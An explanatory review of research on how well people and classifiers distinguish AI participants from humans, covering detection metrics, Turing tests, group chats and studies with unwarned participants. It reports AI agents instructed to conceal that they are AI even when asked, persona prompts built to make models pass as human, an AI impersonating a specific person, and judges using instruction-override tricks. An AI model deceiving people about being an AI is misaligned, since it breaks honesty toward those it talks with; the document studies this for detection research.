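# How well people and software can tell AI participants from humans in mixed populations

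## What is being judged and how success is measured

AI systems now take part in online games, social media, surveys and group chats alongside people, often in the same roles. Researchers have run many tests of whether people or software can tell the two apart. The tests set different tasks and measure success differently, so their main results can look more contradictory than they are.

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes text chats between three teammates who knew each other only as Kevin, Stuart and Bob. In many of the chats, one or two of the teammates were AI programs. Each team had ten minutes to agree on how to rank some items for surviving in winter. Afterwards, each person said whether each of the other two was human or AI, or answered "not sure".

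Such a program is an AI participant, meaning one that acts in a shared setting in a role a person could fill, such as teammate, player, account holder or survey respondent. A mixed population is a group that includes both people and AI participants, where at least some members cannot see who is which. The judge is whoever or whatever decides whether a participant is human. In the chat, the judge is a teammate. Elsewhere it may be a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) or a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The tester scores the judge against the ground truth, which is each participant's real identity. Yan and colleagues knew it because they had put the programs in the chats themselves.

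### Text, account and control

"Is it AI?" can mean at least three things: whether a machine wrote the text, whether software operates the account (logs in, clicks and posts), or whether the account runs without a person in charge, meaning someone who decides what it does and would notice if it went wrong. In the three-person chat, all three questions have the same answer, because a teammate is meant to be either a person at a keyboard or a program that does everything. Outside the laboratory, the answers often differ.

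| Case | Did a machine write the text? | Does software run the account? | Is a person in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person types a comment | No | No | Yes |
| A survey respondent pastes in a chatbot's answers | Yes | No | Yes |
| A script reposts newspaper headlines | No | Yes | Only at the start |
| An agent drafts and posts, and its owner approves each post | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent posts for weeks without supervision | Yes | Yes | Only at the start |

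Cases in the middle rows are not rare. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) separates survey respondents who use a model for part of a task, such as translation or wording, from those who hand the whole study to an agent, but notes that there is no clear cutoff between the two. The same problem arises in research on social media. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) calls a partly automated account a "cyborg", and according to *Exploring social bots* (2024), it is hard to say how much automation makes a person's account a bot.

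Some hybrids would pass one kind of check and fail another. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes campaigns in which verified, real people post messages that a central AI system has written for them. A check on the accounts would clear these people, but a good detector of machine-written text should flag their posts. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only that opened in January 2026, has the reverse problem. Its accounts were nominally AI, but people could prompt their agents to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the regularity of posting times to estimate which agents ran on their own schedule. More than half of the accounts with enough posts to classify looked as if people were steering them.

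A platform's rules can also address one of these questions and ignore another. Reddit now asks some users to verify that a human is behind the account, according to Shrivastava's *Reddit may ask you to verify if you are human*. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* reports that using AI to write posts does not break Reddit's policies, so even an accurate text detector would be a poor way to enforce the verification rule. Testers must first decide which question they are asking, because flagging the survey respondent who pastes in AI-written answers is correct if the question is about text and an error if it is about who runs the account.

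### Hits, false alarms and d′

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a judge who labels participants one at a time. The hit rate is the share of AI participants that the judge calls AI. The false alarm rate is the share of people that the judge wrongly calls AI. Neither means much alone, because a judge who calls everybody AI has a perfect hit rate.

Signal detection theory offers a way to combine the hit rate and the false alarm rate. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the reasoning. Each participant seems more or less AI-like to the judge. AI participants seem more AI-like on average, but the two groups overlap because some people sound mechanical and some programs do not. The judge says "AI" whenever the impression passes some threshold. A suspicious judge sets a lower threshold than a trusting one, and so catches more programs but also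 mistakes more people for AI. Both rates therefore depend on the judge's threshold as well as the judge's ability to tell the groups apart.

The measure d′ ("d-prime") is meant to isolate the ability:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies left of a point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. The result, d′, is the difference, in standard deviations, between the average impression AI participants leave and the average impression people leave. A judge who guesses has a d′ of 0, and a judge who says "AI" more often about people than about AI participants has a negative d′.

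Suppose a judge sees 100 AI participants and 100 people, and flags 70 of the AI participants and 20 of the people as AI. The hit rate is 0.70 and the false alarm rate is 0.20. d′ is the difference between z(0.70), about 0.52, and z(0.20), about −0.84, which is about 1.37. The judge is right about 70 AI participants and 80 people, or 150 out of 200, so the accuracy is 75%.

Now suppose the same judge becomes more reluctant to accuse anyone and flags only 5 of the 100 people. If d′ stays at 1.37, the judge will catch only about 39 of the 100 programs, and accuracy will fall to 67%. This drop comes entirely from the change in threshold, since the judge can still separate the two groups as well as before.

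d′ is independent of the judge's leaning if both sets of impressions follow bell curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal spread particularly doubtful, and testing it requires graded ratings from judges, because a single pair of hit and false alarm rates is not enough. A hundred copies of one model under the same instructions may well vary less than a hundred people do, in which case d′ will shift somewhat with the judge's leaning. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 is also a problem, because its z is infinite. One fix, which Yan and colleagues use, is to add 0.5 to the count of hits and to the count of false alarms, and 1 to the number of participants in each group, before dividing.

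### One at a time or side by side

In many tests, the judge must decide which of two participants is the AI and which is the person, rather than judging participants one at a time. The judge in the invented example would be right about 83% of the time in that format, with the same skill.

This is because the judge no longer needs a threshold and can pick whichever of the two seems more AI-like. On average, the AI's score on that impression exceeds the human's by d′. Each impression has a standard deviation of one, and the variances of independent quantities add, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The judge is right whenever the gap is positive, which happens with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the bell curve back into a share. For a d′ of 1.37, that gives Φ(0.97), or about 83%. This calculation again assumes equal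 spread.

A judge who scores 75% on pairs has a d′ of only about 0.95, and could expect at best 68% when judging one participant at a time. Two studies with different designs may therefore both report 75% but have measured quite different levels of ability, so their accuracy figures cannot be compared until they are converted to a common measure.

In *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), the commercial detector GPTZero labelled 77% of single chat dialogues correctly but picked the right one out of a pair 89% of the time. The formula would predict about 86% for pairs from the 77% figure. The gap may be because the detector's fixed cutoff for single dialogues was badly placed for this material, or because the bell-curve assumptions do not quite hold.

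Software usually returns a score, and the user picks a threshold. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well the scores work across all thresholds. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area beneath it is also a side-by-side measure, because it equals the chance that a random AI participant gets a more AI-like score than a random person. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the invented judge, AUC would be 0.83, the same as the accuracy on pairs. A high AUC does not guarantee that the user's threshold is sensible.

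In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to pick out the person. The machine's win rate is the share of rounds in which the judge picks the machine instead. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) defines it this way, which makes it equal to 100% minus the judge's accuracy. A judge with 83% accuracy, for example, would give the machine a win rate of 17%. Guessing produces a win rate of 50%. A rate well above 50% means that judges are detecting a real difference between the person and the machine but mistaking which is which.

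All of this leaves out how common AI participants are. The base rate is their real share of the population, and it can make plain accuracy nearly useless. If only 10 participants in 100 are AI, a judge who calls everyone human is 90% accurate, whereas the invented judge, who can actually tell the groups apart, manages 79%. Anyone who means to act on a flag needs precision, the share of flagged participants that really are AI:

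precision = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

With equal numbers of AI participants and people, 70 of every 90 flags from the invented judge are correct, a precision of 78%. Precision drops quickly as AI participants become rarer. d′ and AUC do not take the base rate into account, so a good value on either does not guarantee that most flags in a given population will be correct.

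### Design choices that decide what a test shows

Whether judges are warned that some participants may be AI matters a great deal. Yan and colleagues told people only that they would work with other participants and raised the possibility of AI after the chat had ended, so the judges had to assess a conversation they'd had no reason to scrutinise. Judges in a Turing test are alert from the first message. A warning may make judges look harder, which would raise d′, or only make them more suspicious, which would raise hits and false alarms together. Readers can't distinguish these effects from the hit rate alone. The answer options also affect the hit rate. Yan and colleagues allowed "not sure" and calculated the hit rate as a share of all AI teammates, so an unsure answer lowers it as much as a wrong one.

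Some judges can ask questions, while others only read transcripts. Jones and Bergen's judges could question their partners, and those who said something odd to see the reaction were among the most accurate. A judge who reads a finished transcript has to rely on someone else's questions. This can help if the questioner was trying to expose a machine, and Hager and colleagues caution that their transcripts may therefore contain more clues than ordinary conversation.

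Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, review tests that lasted from two to 25 minutes, and ran their own without a time limit. They point out that a judge with five minutes and two partners has to split the time between them, which may cancel some of the theoretical advantage of comparing them side by side. A machine can also use up the time by writing long replies.

The instructions given to the AI can matter as much as the choice of model. A persona prompt tells a model to play a particular kind of person, for example a shy young one who uses slang. In Jones and Bergen's test, GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 36% without such a prompt and 73% with it. They chose that prompt from five they had tried, so the higher figure reflects deliberate work to make the model convincing. Yan and colleagues instructed their agents to use casual language with occasional imperfections,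 and scheduled their messages at irregular times. Results like these therefore measure the combination of model, prompt and timing rather than the model alone.

Measured accuracy also depends on where the true labels come from. An experimenter who inserts the AI participants knows which ones they are. On a live platform, researchers usually have to infer the labels, as Li did from posting times, but an agent can post irregularly for reasons unrelated to human involvement. If the labels come from an earlier detector, a high score may show little more than that the two detectors agree. The label "human" can also be wrong when the people are paid volunteers on their own computers. In a pilot survey by Rilla and colleagues, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. This does not prove that they used a chatbot, but it makes their answers hard to vouch for. If 20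 out of 100 supposedly human answers came from a chatbot, a flawless detector of machine-written text would appear to have a false alarm rate of 20%.

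## Testing people who know that an AI may be present

Researchers usually test judges who know an AI may be present either with a single partner (a one-partner test) or with a person and a machine side by side (a three-party test), as in the game Alan Turing proposed in 1950. One-partner tests are closer to ordinary life online, where people meet strangers without a known human alongside for comparison, but the results depend on how readily the judge suspects people. Three-party tests remove that influence and are probably also harder for the machine, which has to seem more human than an actual person. In both designs the judge is looking for an AI, so the scores may well overstate how well people would detect one without a warning.

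### One partner at a time

By far the largest one-partner test is an online game that the Israeli company AI21 Labs released in 2023. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 1.5 million people played it in the first month. Each chat lasted two minutes, and players had 20 seconds to write each message of up to 100 characters, so a typical chat had four or five messages from each side. Players guessed correctly in 68% of games overall, in 60% of games against a bot and in 73% of games against a person. The overall figure depends on how often players met a bot, which the three percentages imply was in roughly two games out of five.

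The bots ran on several language models of the time, including GPT-4. The designers gave each bot a character, often with a name, a job and a home town, and supplied some with local news and weather. Many bots made deliberate spelling mistakes, and some left the chat if a player was offensive. Human players also pretended to be bots, and variants of "As an AI language model" became some of the most common phrases in people's messages. Some of the 27% of people whom players took for machines were therefore trying to be mistaken for one. Players would probably have done better if the people they met had all wanted to be recognised as human.

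Taken at face value, the figures give a hit rate of 0.60 and a false alarm rate of 0.27. Since z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.27) is about −0.61, d′ is about 0.87. A judge with this d′ does much better than guessing but still often makes mistakes.

d′ also helps with the results for different styles of play. Very polite players recognised 81% of the people they met but only 52% of the bots. This is mostly a matter of leaning: they said "human" more often to everyone, and their d′ of 0.93 is barely above the average. Players who used rude or vulgar language recognised 76% of people and 64% of bots, which gives a d′ of about 1.06. That looks like a real, if modest, gain in ability. It doesn't follow that rudeness works, since nobody assigned players to be rude, and the ruder players may simply have been better at the game. Players who commented on spelling caught only 55% of bots. Jannai and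 colleagues suspect that these players noticed a mistake and took it as proof of a human, when the designers had put it there on purpose.

In a one-partner test, the rate at which judges call an AI human should be compared with the rate at which they call real people human, which need not be 50%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges called GPT-4 human after 54% of five-minute chats, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, after 22%. They called real people human 67% of the time, according to a review of the experiment in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025). Judges therefore correctly labelled GPT-4 as an AI at a rate of 0.46 (the hit rate) and mislabelled people as AI at a rate of 0.33 (the false alarm rate), which gives a d′ of about 0.34. They were poor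 at the task, but could tell GPT-4 from people slightly better than the first paper's title suggests.

### One human against one AI

The best evidence from three-party tests comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the journal version of a 2025 paper, with a longer test added. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and a separate group of 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays members of the public to take part in research.

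Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human another judge had to identify. The judge saw two conversations side by side, one with the human and one with the AI, and sent the first message in each. After at most five minutes, the judge said which one they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The software delayed the AI's replies in proportion to the length of the messages, so that their speed would not reveal the AI. Participants did not learn after each round whether they had been right.

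All the language models received at least the basic prompt, which told them that they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that they were human. It also included the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to play the shy young person who uses slang. The table combines the results for students and Prolific workers, and also includes the longer test described below. The last column converts each win rate to d′ with the formula for side-by-side judgements.

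| AI participant | Time limit | Games | Win rate | Implied d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 5 minutes | 254 | 73% | −0.9 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 5 minutes | 247 | 56% | −0.2 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 5 minutes | 123 | 38% | +0.4 |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 5 minutes | 141 | 36% | +0.5 |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 133 | 23% | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 5 minutes | 125 | 21% | +1.1 |
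| GPT-5, persona prompt | 15 minutes | 150 | 59% | −0.3 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 15 minutes | 151 | 56% | −0.2 |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 95 | 17% | +1.4 |

ELIZA served as a check on whether the judges were guessing at random. If they had been, it would have won half of its games too. Some of its wins came from judges who expected an AI to be pleasant, including one who wrote "I don't think AI would be so rude."

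The students were better than the Prolific workers at identifying every AI. With the persona prompt, LLaMa won 45% of its games against students and 65% against Prolific workers. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on shared knowledge, such as the latest slang or where to eat on campus. Students still judged GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt to be the human, over a fellow student, 69% of the time.

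The longer test used 205 new participants from Prolific, and every game lasted the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, using the same persona prompt. Judges exchanged nearly three times as many messages as before but were still no better than chance at picking the human over either language model. The difference between GPT-5's 59% win rate and 50% was borderline statistically significant, and LLaMa's 56% win rate was not significantly different from 50%.

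### Why judges can do worse than chance

Judges picked the human over GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt only 27% of the time, which implies a d′ of √2 × z(0.27), or about −0.87. Players in the 2023 game had a d′ of about +0.87, so they could have expected to pick the human 73% of the time in a side-by-side test. The two values are equally far from chance only by coincidence. The tests differed in models, prompts, length and judges, so the gap between the values doesn't measure how much harder the task became.

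The negative d′ shows that the conversations contained evidence of who was human, but the judges misinterpreted it. Reversing all of their verdicts would have given the right answer 73% of the time. The same reversal would have failed when the model had the basic prompt, because the judges were mostly right in that case. Software can sometimes use such evidence. The best language model that Hager and colleagues tried picked the all-human dialogue from a pair 78% of the time.

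Jones and Bergen explain the result by noting that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave. A program can fit that idea of a person better than many people do. They add that any two people would probably not split the votes evenly either, since some people seem more typically human than others. The human participants had no coaching, and they might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introvert who uses slang.

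The judges mostly made conversation rather than testing intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about things like opinions, feelings and humour in 50%. In 19% they asked whether the partner was human, and in 12% they tested knowledge or reasoning. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned language style (27%), such as a typo or a casual phrase, followed by how the conversation flowed (23%).

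Verdicts were most accurate when judges made odd remarks, and next most accurate when they used a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had been told before. The popular approaches were less accurate. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, because models learn from a great deal of text about what it is like to be in love or to feel the wind and can answer such questions easily. Verdicts were also more accurate when judges based them on how a partner handled questions, or on a partner not knowing something that an AI should know.

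A Finnish test shows how a cue can mislead judges. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to do well because models learn from relatively little Finnish text and because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. In each of 36 games, a judge put written questions to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2 and saw both answers at once. The judge's final verdict was correct in 17 games and wrong in 16. In the other three, the judge was too unsure for the verdict to count.

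The judges also gave a verdict and a reason after each question, and Segersven and Henttonen sorted these by the kind of evidence used. Judgements based on language were wrong more often than right. In 23 cases, the judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and only two of those verdicts were correct. Judgements based on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, were right slightly more often than wrong, and those based on the known weaknesses of language models did somewhat better. The overall result was therefore no better than chance partly because an often used but misleading cue offset the helpful ones. The sample was also small. Of the 33 verdicts that counted, 52% were correct, which is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 35% to 67%.

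### Whether the prompt or the short chats explain the result

Temtsin and colleagues designed a three-party test to follow Turing's instructions as closely as possible, and got a very different result. They tested GPT-4-Turbo at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with no time limit. The judge sat in a separate room with two laptops, one for each conversation, and ended the game by sticking a "human" or "computer" label on each laptop. The judge was right in 36 of 37 games (97%), which implies a d′ of about 2.7, far above any figure in the table.

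They also ran the game Turing used to introduce his test, in which a man pretends to be a woman and the judge has to tell him from a real woman. On their reading of Turing, a machine passes if judges are no better at spotting it than at spotting the man. Judges identified the man in 16 of 37 games (43%), which is indistinguishable from guessing. GPT-4-Turbo clearly failed by either standard.

Temtsin and colleagues argue that the five-minute limit in other studies gives judges too little time. In their test, games against the computer lasted about 14 minutes on average, and only four of all 74 games, including those without a computer, ended within five minutes. But the length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right, so their data offer little support for the idea that time made the difference. Temtsin and colleagues recommend a limit of 14 to 23 minutes for studies that compare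 judges with chance, a range that includes Jones and Bergen's 15-minute test. The Finnish games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges typically asked only about five questions because they were also answering someone else's.

More time may still help judges a little. In the five-minute games against LLaMa, judges tended to be more accurate in longer conversations. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa's win rate with the persona prompt was 65% in the five-minute test and 56% in the 15-minute one, although a gap that size could easily be due to chance. The fall from GPT-4.5's 76% among Prolific workers to GPT-5's 59% is larger, but the model changed as well as the time limit. These results are weak evidence about contact that lasts for days, and Jones and Bergen suggest trying tests of an hour or more.

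The wording of the prompt seems a more likely reason for the 97%. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a student at the university and make frequent grammatical errors, but also to answer in formal language, which is one of the traits judges most readily take as a sign of AI. The contradictory prompt and the earlier model might account for most of the result, but only a test that varied the prompt and the time limit separately could confirm this. Even without a persona, the later model GPT-4o fooled Jones and Bergen's judges in 21% of games.

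*Judging the Judges*, by Rathi, Bergen and Jones, shows the effect of the prompt alone most clearly. The same model, GPT-4o, played under several sets of instructions, and other participants then read the transcripts and judged one partner at a time. They called real people human 73% of the time. They called GPT-4o human 30% of the time when it was told little more than to persuade the judge, 64% when it played a moody, sarcastic character, and 84% when it wrote informally with mistakes.

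One could therefore object that such tests measure the prompt writer's skill. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that a developer could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. But they accept that the models' inability to work out for themselves what would seem human matters. In UC San Diego's statement *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen distinguishes between having the ability to seem human and knowing what that would take.

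The Finnish test suggests that this gap may have narrowed. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt, instead of writing a persona themselves. The suggested prompt described an ordinary Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, sometimes forgets details, and avoids balanced arguments and constant friendliness. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which may have helped by removing a possible clue.

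The objection matters very little to someone worried about deliberate impersonation, since an impersonator can write a persona prompt or ask a model for one. It matters more for estimating how many AI participants would go unnoticed when nobody has tried to disguise them. The results with basic prompts are a better guide to that, and judges in those tests usually did better than chance.

### Group chats, forum threads and friends

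Group chats resemble most mixed populations more closely than interviews with one or two partners do. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) put 17 people and 19 AI participants together in chat rooms of four for three minutes, with no set topic. Afterwards everyone, including the AI participants, had to say which of the others were human. The people scored 72% and the AI participants 47%.

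The 72% is difficult to interpret. Di Maio and colleagues state that an answer counted as correct only if it named all of the other humans in the room and nobody else, which random guessing would achieve one time in eight. But they also report that only half of the participants whom people named as human were human, which would be surprising if nearly three-quarters of the answers were perfect. If 72% is instead the share of individual participants whom people labelled correctly, the judges were no more accurate than if they had called everyone AI. This is because when half of the "human" labels are wrong, the total number of errors equals the number of humans, and calling everyone AI produces the same number of errors. The judges would still have had real ability to tell humans from AIs, with a d′ of about 1.1.

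These AI participants also made the task fairly easy. They ran on small, freely available models. They sent about three and a half times as many messages as people did, and their messages were more than three times as long. People averaged five words a message and made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the AI participants. A better-disguised AI would leave fewer of these clues.

*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could tell real Reddit threads from threads written by a language model. Each generated thread had the same topic and number of comments as a real one, and a similar length. The 203 judges saw the two side by side and picked the human one 61% of the time. They were right 66% of the time when GPT-4o had written the other thread, and 56% when Llama 3 70B had. The researchers told the models to behave like Reddit users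 but didn't give them particular characters.

Judges did best with threads of eight comments and fell back towards chance with 16, perhaps because they got tired. The most successful judges most often mentioned a lack of humour or sarcasm in the AI threads, followed by formality. Some complained that the AI was long-winded, even though the models had instructions to match the length of the human comments. Judges were right 61% of the time, which is better than chance. Bouleimen and colleagues point out that the error rate was above 30%, and they treat 30% as the traditional threshold for passing a Turing test, but Turing gave that figure as a forecast. Each thread was either all human or all AI, so the test doesn't show whether readers could pick out one AI commenter among human ones.

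*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) first tested, without any AI, whether people can tell someone they know from an impersonator. In groups of three who knew each other well, one person tried to impersonate another in a text chat while the third tried to tell which was the real one. The judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not distinguishable from guessing. One reason may be that the rules forbade personal questions. Everyone had to discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper.

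Wellyanto and colleagues then built an AI impersonator of the lead author from his personality test results, a short autobiography and an archive of over 430,000 of his messages. Twenty of his friends and colleagues acted as judges. When the AI and one of his friends both imitated him, judges chose the AI in seven of ten rounds. When the AI competed with the author himself, they chose the author in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The second is consistent with judges guessing, but also with judges being right 80% of the time, so it is weak evidence that an AI can replace a particular person among friends. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe a separate experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which imitations failed to convince the person's acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

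AI may be easier to detect in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that hold spoken conversations, human judges classified 73% of dialogues correctly.

### Whether expertise or practice helps judges

People who say they know a lot about AI have not been noticeably better judges. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots had a consistent effect in Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests, and neither predicted accuracy in the 15-minute test. Rathi and colleagues also found no effect of knowledge or experience. In the group chats of Di Maio and colleagues, 13 people with a background in computing scored 73%, about the same as all participants together, though the other backgrounds had only one or two people each. The most accurate judges of all, in the test of GPT-4-Turbo, came from a group that excluded computer science students.

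These comparisons mostly rely on what people say about themselves, which may be a poor measure of the relevant knowledge. Segersven and Henttonen argue that judges need to know both how people in their community talk and what current models can do. Their Finnish judges presumably knew how Finns talk, but many believed that a model could not write convincing colloquial Finnish. Someone who learned to spot AI from the chatbots of a few years ago might do worse at it than someone who has no idea what to look for.

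Specialist knowledge of the topic may be more useful. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model used the slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This seems to conflict with Jones and Bergen's finding that questions about human experiences were among the least effective. Such questions may work only when the judge has had the experience and can recognise a wrong answer. None of these sources reports a test that compared how climbers and non-climbers judged the same answers.

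Practice alone doesn't seem to improve accuracy much. Judges in Rathi and colleagues' study each read 50 transcripts and did not improve. In Jones and Bergen's study, accuracy was related to the number of rounds completed for Prolific workers but not for students. Judges in both studies weren't told after each verdict whether they had been right, so they had no way to correct bad habits. Players in the 2023 game saw a running score, but the published figures are averages over all games and don't show whether regular players improved.

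Rathi and colleagues compared judges who could ask questions in live chats with people who only read the transcripts. The live judges were right 64% of the time and the readers 60% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the live judges may not have used their questions well.

Judges' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In the games between friends that Wellyanto and colleagues ran, judges who picked the wrong person were 72% confident on average, compared with 86% for those who were right. In Jones and Bergen's study, students' estimates of their own accuracy were somewhat related to their actual accuracy, but Prolific workers' estimates were not.

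It isn't yet known whether training would help judges. Jones and Bergen propose giving judges practice with feedback, recruiting experts in AI or psychology, and teaching the tricks that the most accurate judges used, such as trying to override the model's instructions. It's unclear whether the tricks made those judges more accurate, since skilled judges may have been more likely to think of them. Teaching the tricks to a randomly chosen group of judges would settle this, but a fair trial would also have to include AI participants whose developers had prepared them for the same tricks.

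## Testing people who have not been told that an AI may be present

Most people who meet an AI participant online are not trying to spot one. Under the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. Yan and colleagues argue that people also assume their chat partners are human, so they never consider whether a partner who replies fluently and to the point might be a program.

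If warning judges that an AI may be present affects how well they detect it, tests with warned judges may be a poor guide to how often people fail to notice an AI they haven't been told about. Measuring that requires judges who had no reason to look for one.

### Asking only afterwards

One way to run such a test is to ask about AI only at the end, as Yan and colleagues did in their three-person chats. The researchers instructed the agents never to reveal that they were AI, even if asked, and explained the deception to participants in a debriefing.

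*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact wording of the question. Participants first reported which name they'd had in the chat, to check that they remembered who was who, then completed statements such as "I believe Kevin was" with "Human", "AI" or "Not sure". The researchers left 34 people out of the analysis of detection because the name they gave didn't match the records. Without the "Not sure" option, people with no idea would have had to guess, and many would probably have guessed "Human" by default.

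If a question asked afterwards lists "AI" among the answers, it alerts people to that possibility, and they can then search their memory for clues. The test therefore measures what people can work out in retrospect, which may be more than they would have suspected unprompted. An open question about whether anything had seemed odd, asked before any mention of AI, would come closer to measuring spontaneous suspicion.

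### Ten minutes with hidden AI teammates

Yan and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific in August and September 2025 and have published two analyses of the experiment. Each group of three included zero, one or two AIs. Besides the survival exercise, some groups discussed whom a self-driving car should protect in an accident, and others invented a film plot involving artificial general intelligence. The last two tasks may have made people think about AI, although not as a possible teammate.

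Some of the AI teammates were supportive, encouraging others and looking for agreement. Others were contrarian and questioned whatever the group seemed to be settling on. Each AI teammate checked the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50% chance of posting each time, but could not post more than three messages in a row.

The analysis of identity judgements covers 786 people, who each judged two teammates.

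| Teammate | Called AI | Called human | "Not sure" | Total judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 217 (32%) | 358 (52%) | 110 (16%) | 685 |
| Human | 245 (28%) | 495 (56%) | 147 (17%) | 887 |

The hit rate was 31.7% and the false alarm rate 27.6%, which gives a d′ of 0.117. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.007 to 0.257, so the result is compatible with guessing. Even at the top of that range, a judge shown one AI and one human would pick the AI only 57% of the time. Leaving out the unsure answers raises both rates but barely changes d′. Neither the task nor the agents' manner made a reliable difference.

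However, people also rated how human each teammate seemed on a seven-point scale, and they gave human teammates slightly higher scores, averaging 5.4 compared with 5.1 for AI teammates. The difference is statistically reliable but less than a fifth of a standard deviation, so the ratings would be of little use for telling whether any one teammate was an AI.

The false alarm rate is higher than one would expect if people presume that others are human. Players of the 2023 game *Human or Not?*, who knew that they might meet a bot, called 27% of real people AI, almost the same share as the unwarned participants did. But they caught 60% of the bots, nearly twice the unwarned participants' hit rate. The unwarned participants may have presumed during the chat that the others were human, then stopped when the researchers asked about it. The tests also used different agents and answer options, so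 the comparison doesn't show that the missing warning lowered the hit rate. To isolate the warning's effect, researchers would have to use the same agents and tasks and warn a randomly chosen half of the groups.

Yan and colleagues tested AI literacy in 349 of the participants and found no reliable link between it and detection (the correlation was 0.075). Personality, age and education made no reliable difference either. The researchers conclude that nearly everyone was equally poor at the task, but two judgements per person are too few to show this. Someone who judged one AI and one human could get only zero, one or two right. With so few possible scores, a few skilled judges would be almost impossible to find, and a modest benefit of AI literacy would be easy to miss.

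The agents influenced people even when people failed to identify them. In groups of two people and one contrarian AI, people felt about two-thirds of a standard deviation less safe speaking up and taking risks than people in all-human groups did. Raters who did not know which groups contained AI also rated these groups' discussions worse. A supportive AI improved the discussion. These effects remained when the researchers controlled for how well each person had identified their teammates.

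### Cues that software used and people missed

The chats contained plenty of evidence about which member was the AI. Yan and colleagues trained a classifier on measurements of each member's messages, such as how varied the vocabulary was and how long replies took. They used 149 groups of two people and one AI, and tested the classifier on groups left out of its training. It reached an AUC of 0.983, and the member it rated most AI-like was the AI in 95.3% of the groups, compared with the third expected from random picks. On the bell-curve assumptions, that AUC corresponds to a d′ of about 3, compared with 0.117 for the participants.

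Reply times were not needed for this result. Without them, the classifier picked the AI in 96.6% of groups. The useful information was in the language:

- The AI teammates used fewer function words, the small grammatical words such as "the" and "of".
- Their vocabulary was more varied.
- Their tone was more positive.
- They scored higher on a measure of conversational style.

The more conversational a teammate was, the less likely people were to call it AI, even though the more conversational members of the mixed groups were more likely to be AI. This is probably because the agents were told to write casually and may have overdone a style that people associate with humans. Players of *Human or Not?* who relied on spelling and Finnish judges who relied on colloquial language were similarly misled.

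Reply speed was another poor guide to which teammates were AI. People were more likely to call a teammate AI if it replied quickly, and their explanations for that answer often included words like "fast", "quick" and "script". But in groups with two people and one AI, reply times did not reliably separate the AI from the people, and across all the groups the AI teammates were slower. Each cue had only a weak effect on people's answers, and all the measured cues together hardly predicted them. Most explanations were general remarks about how human or fluent the teammate had seemed.

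The classifier had advantages over the participants. It was trained on labelled chats with the same agents, all built to one design with two manners, while the participants had never knowingly met any of them. When it picked one member per group, it also used the rule that exactly one was AI. Its success shows that about ten messages per person contained enough information to identify these agents, but not that it would recognise an agent with a different prompt.

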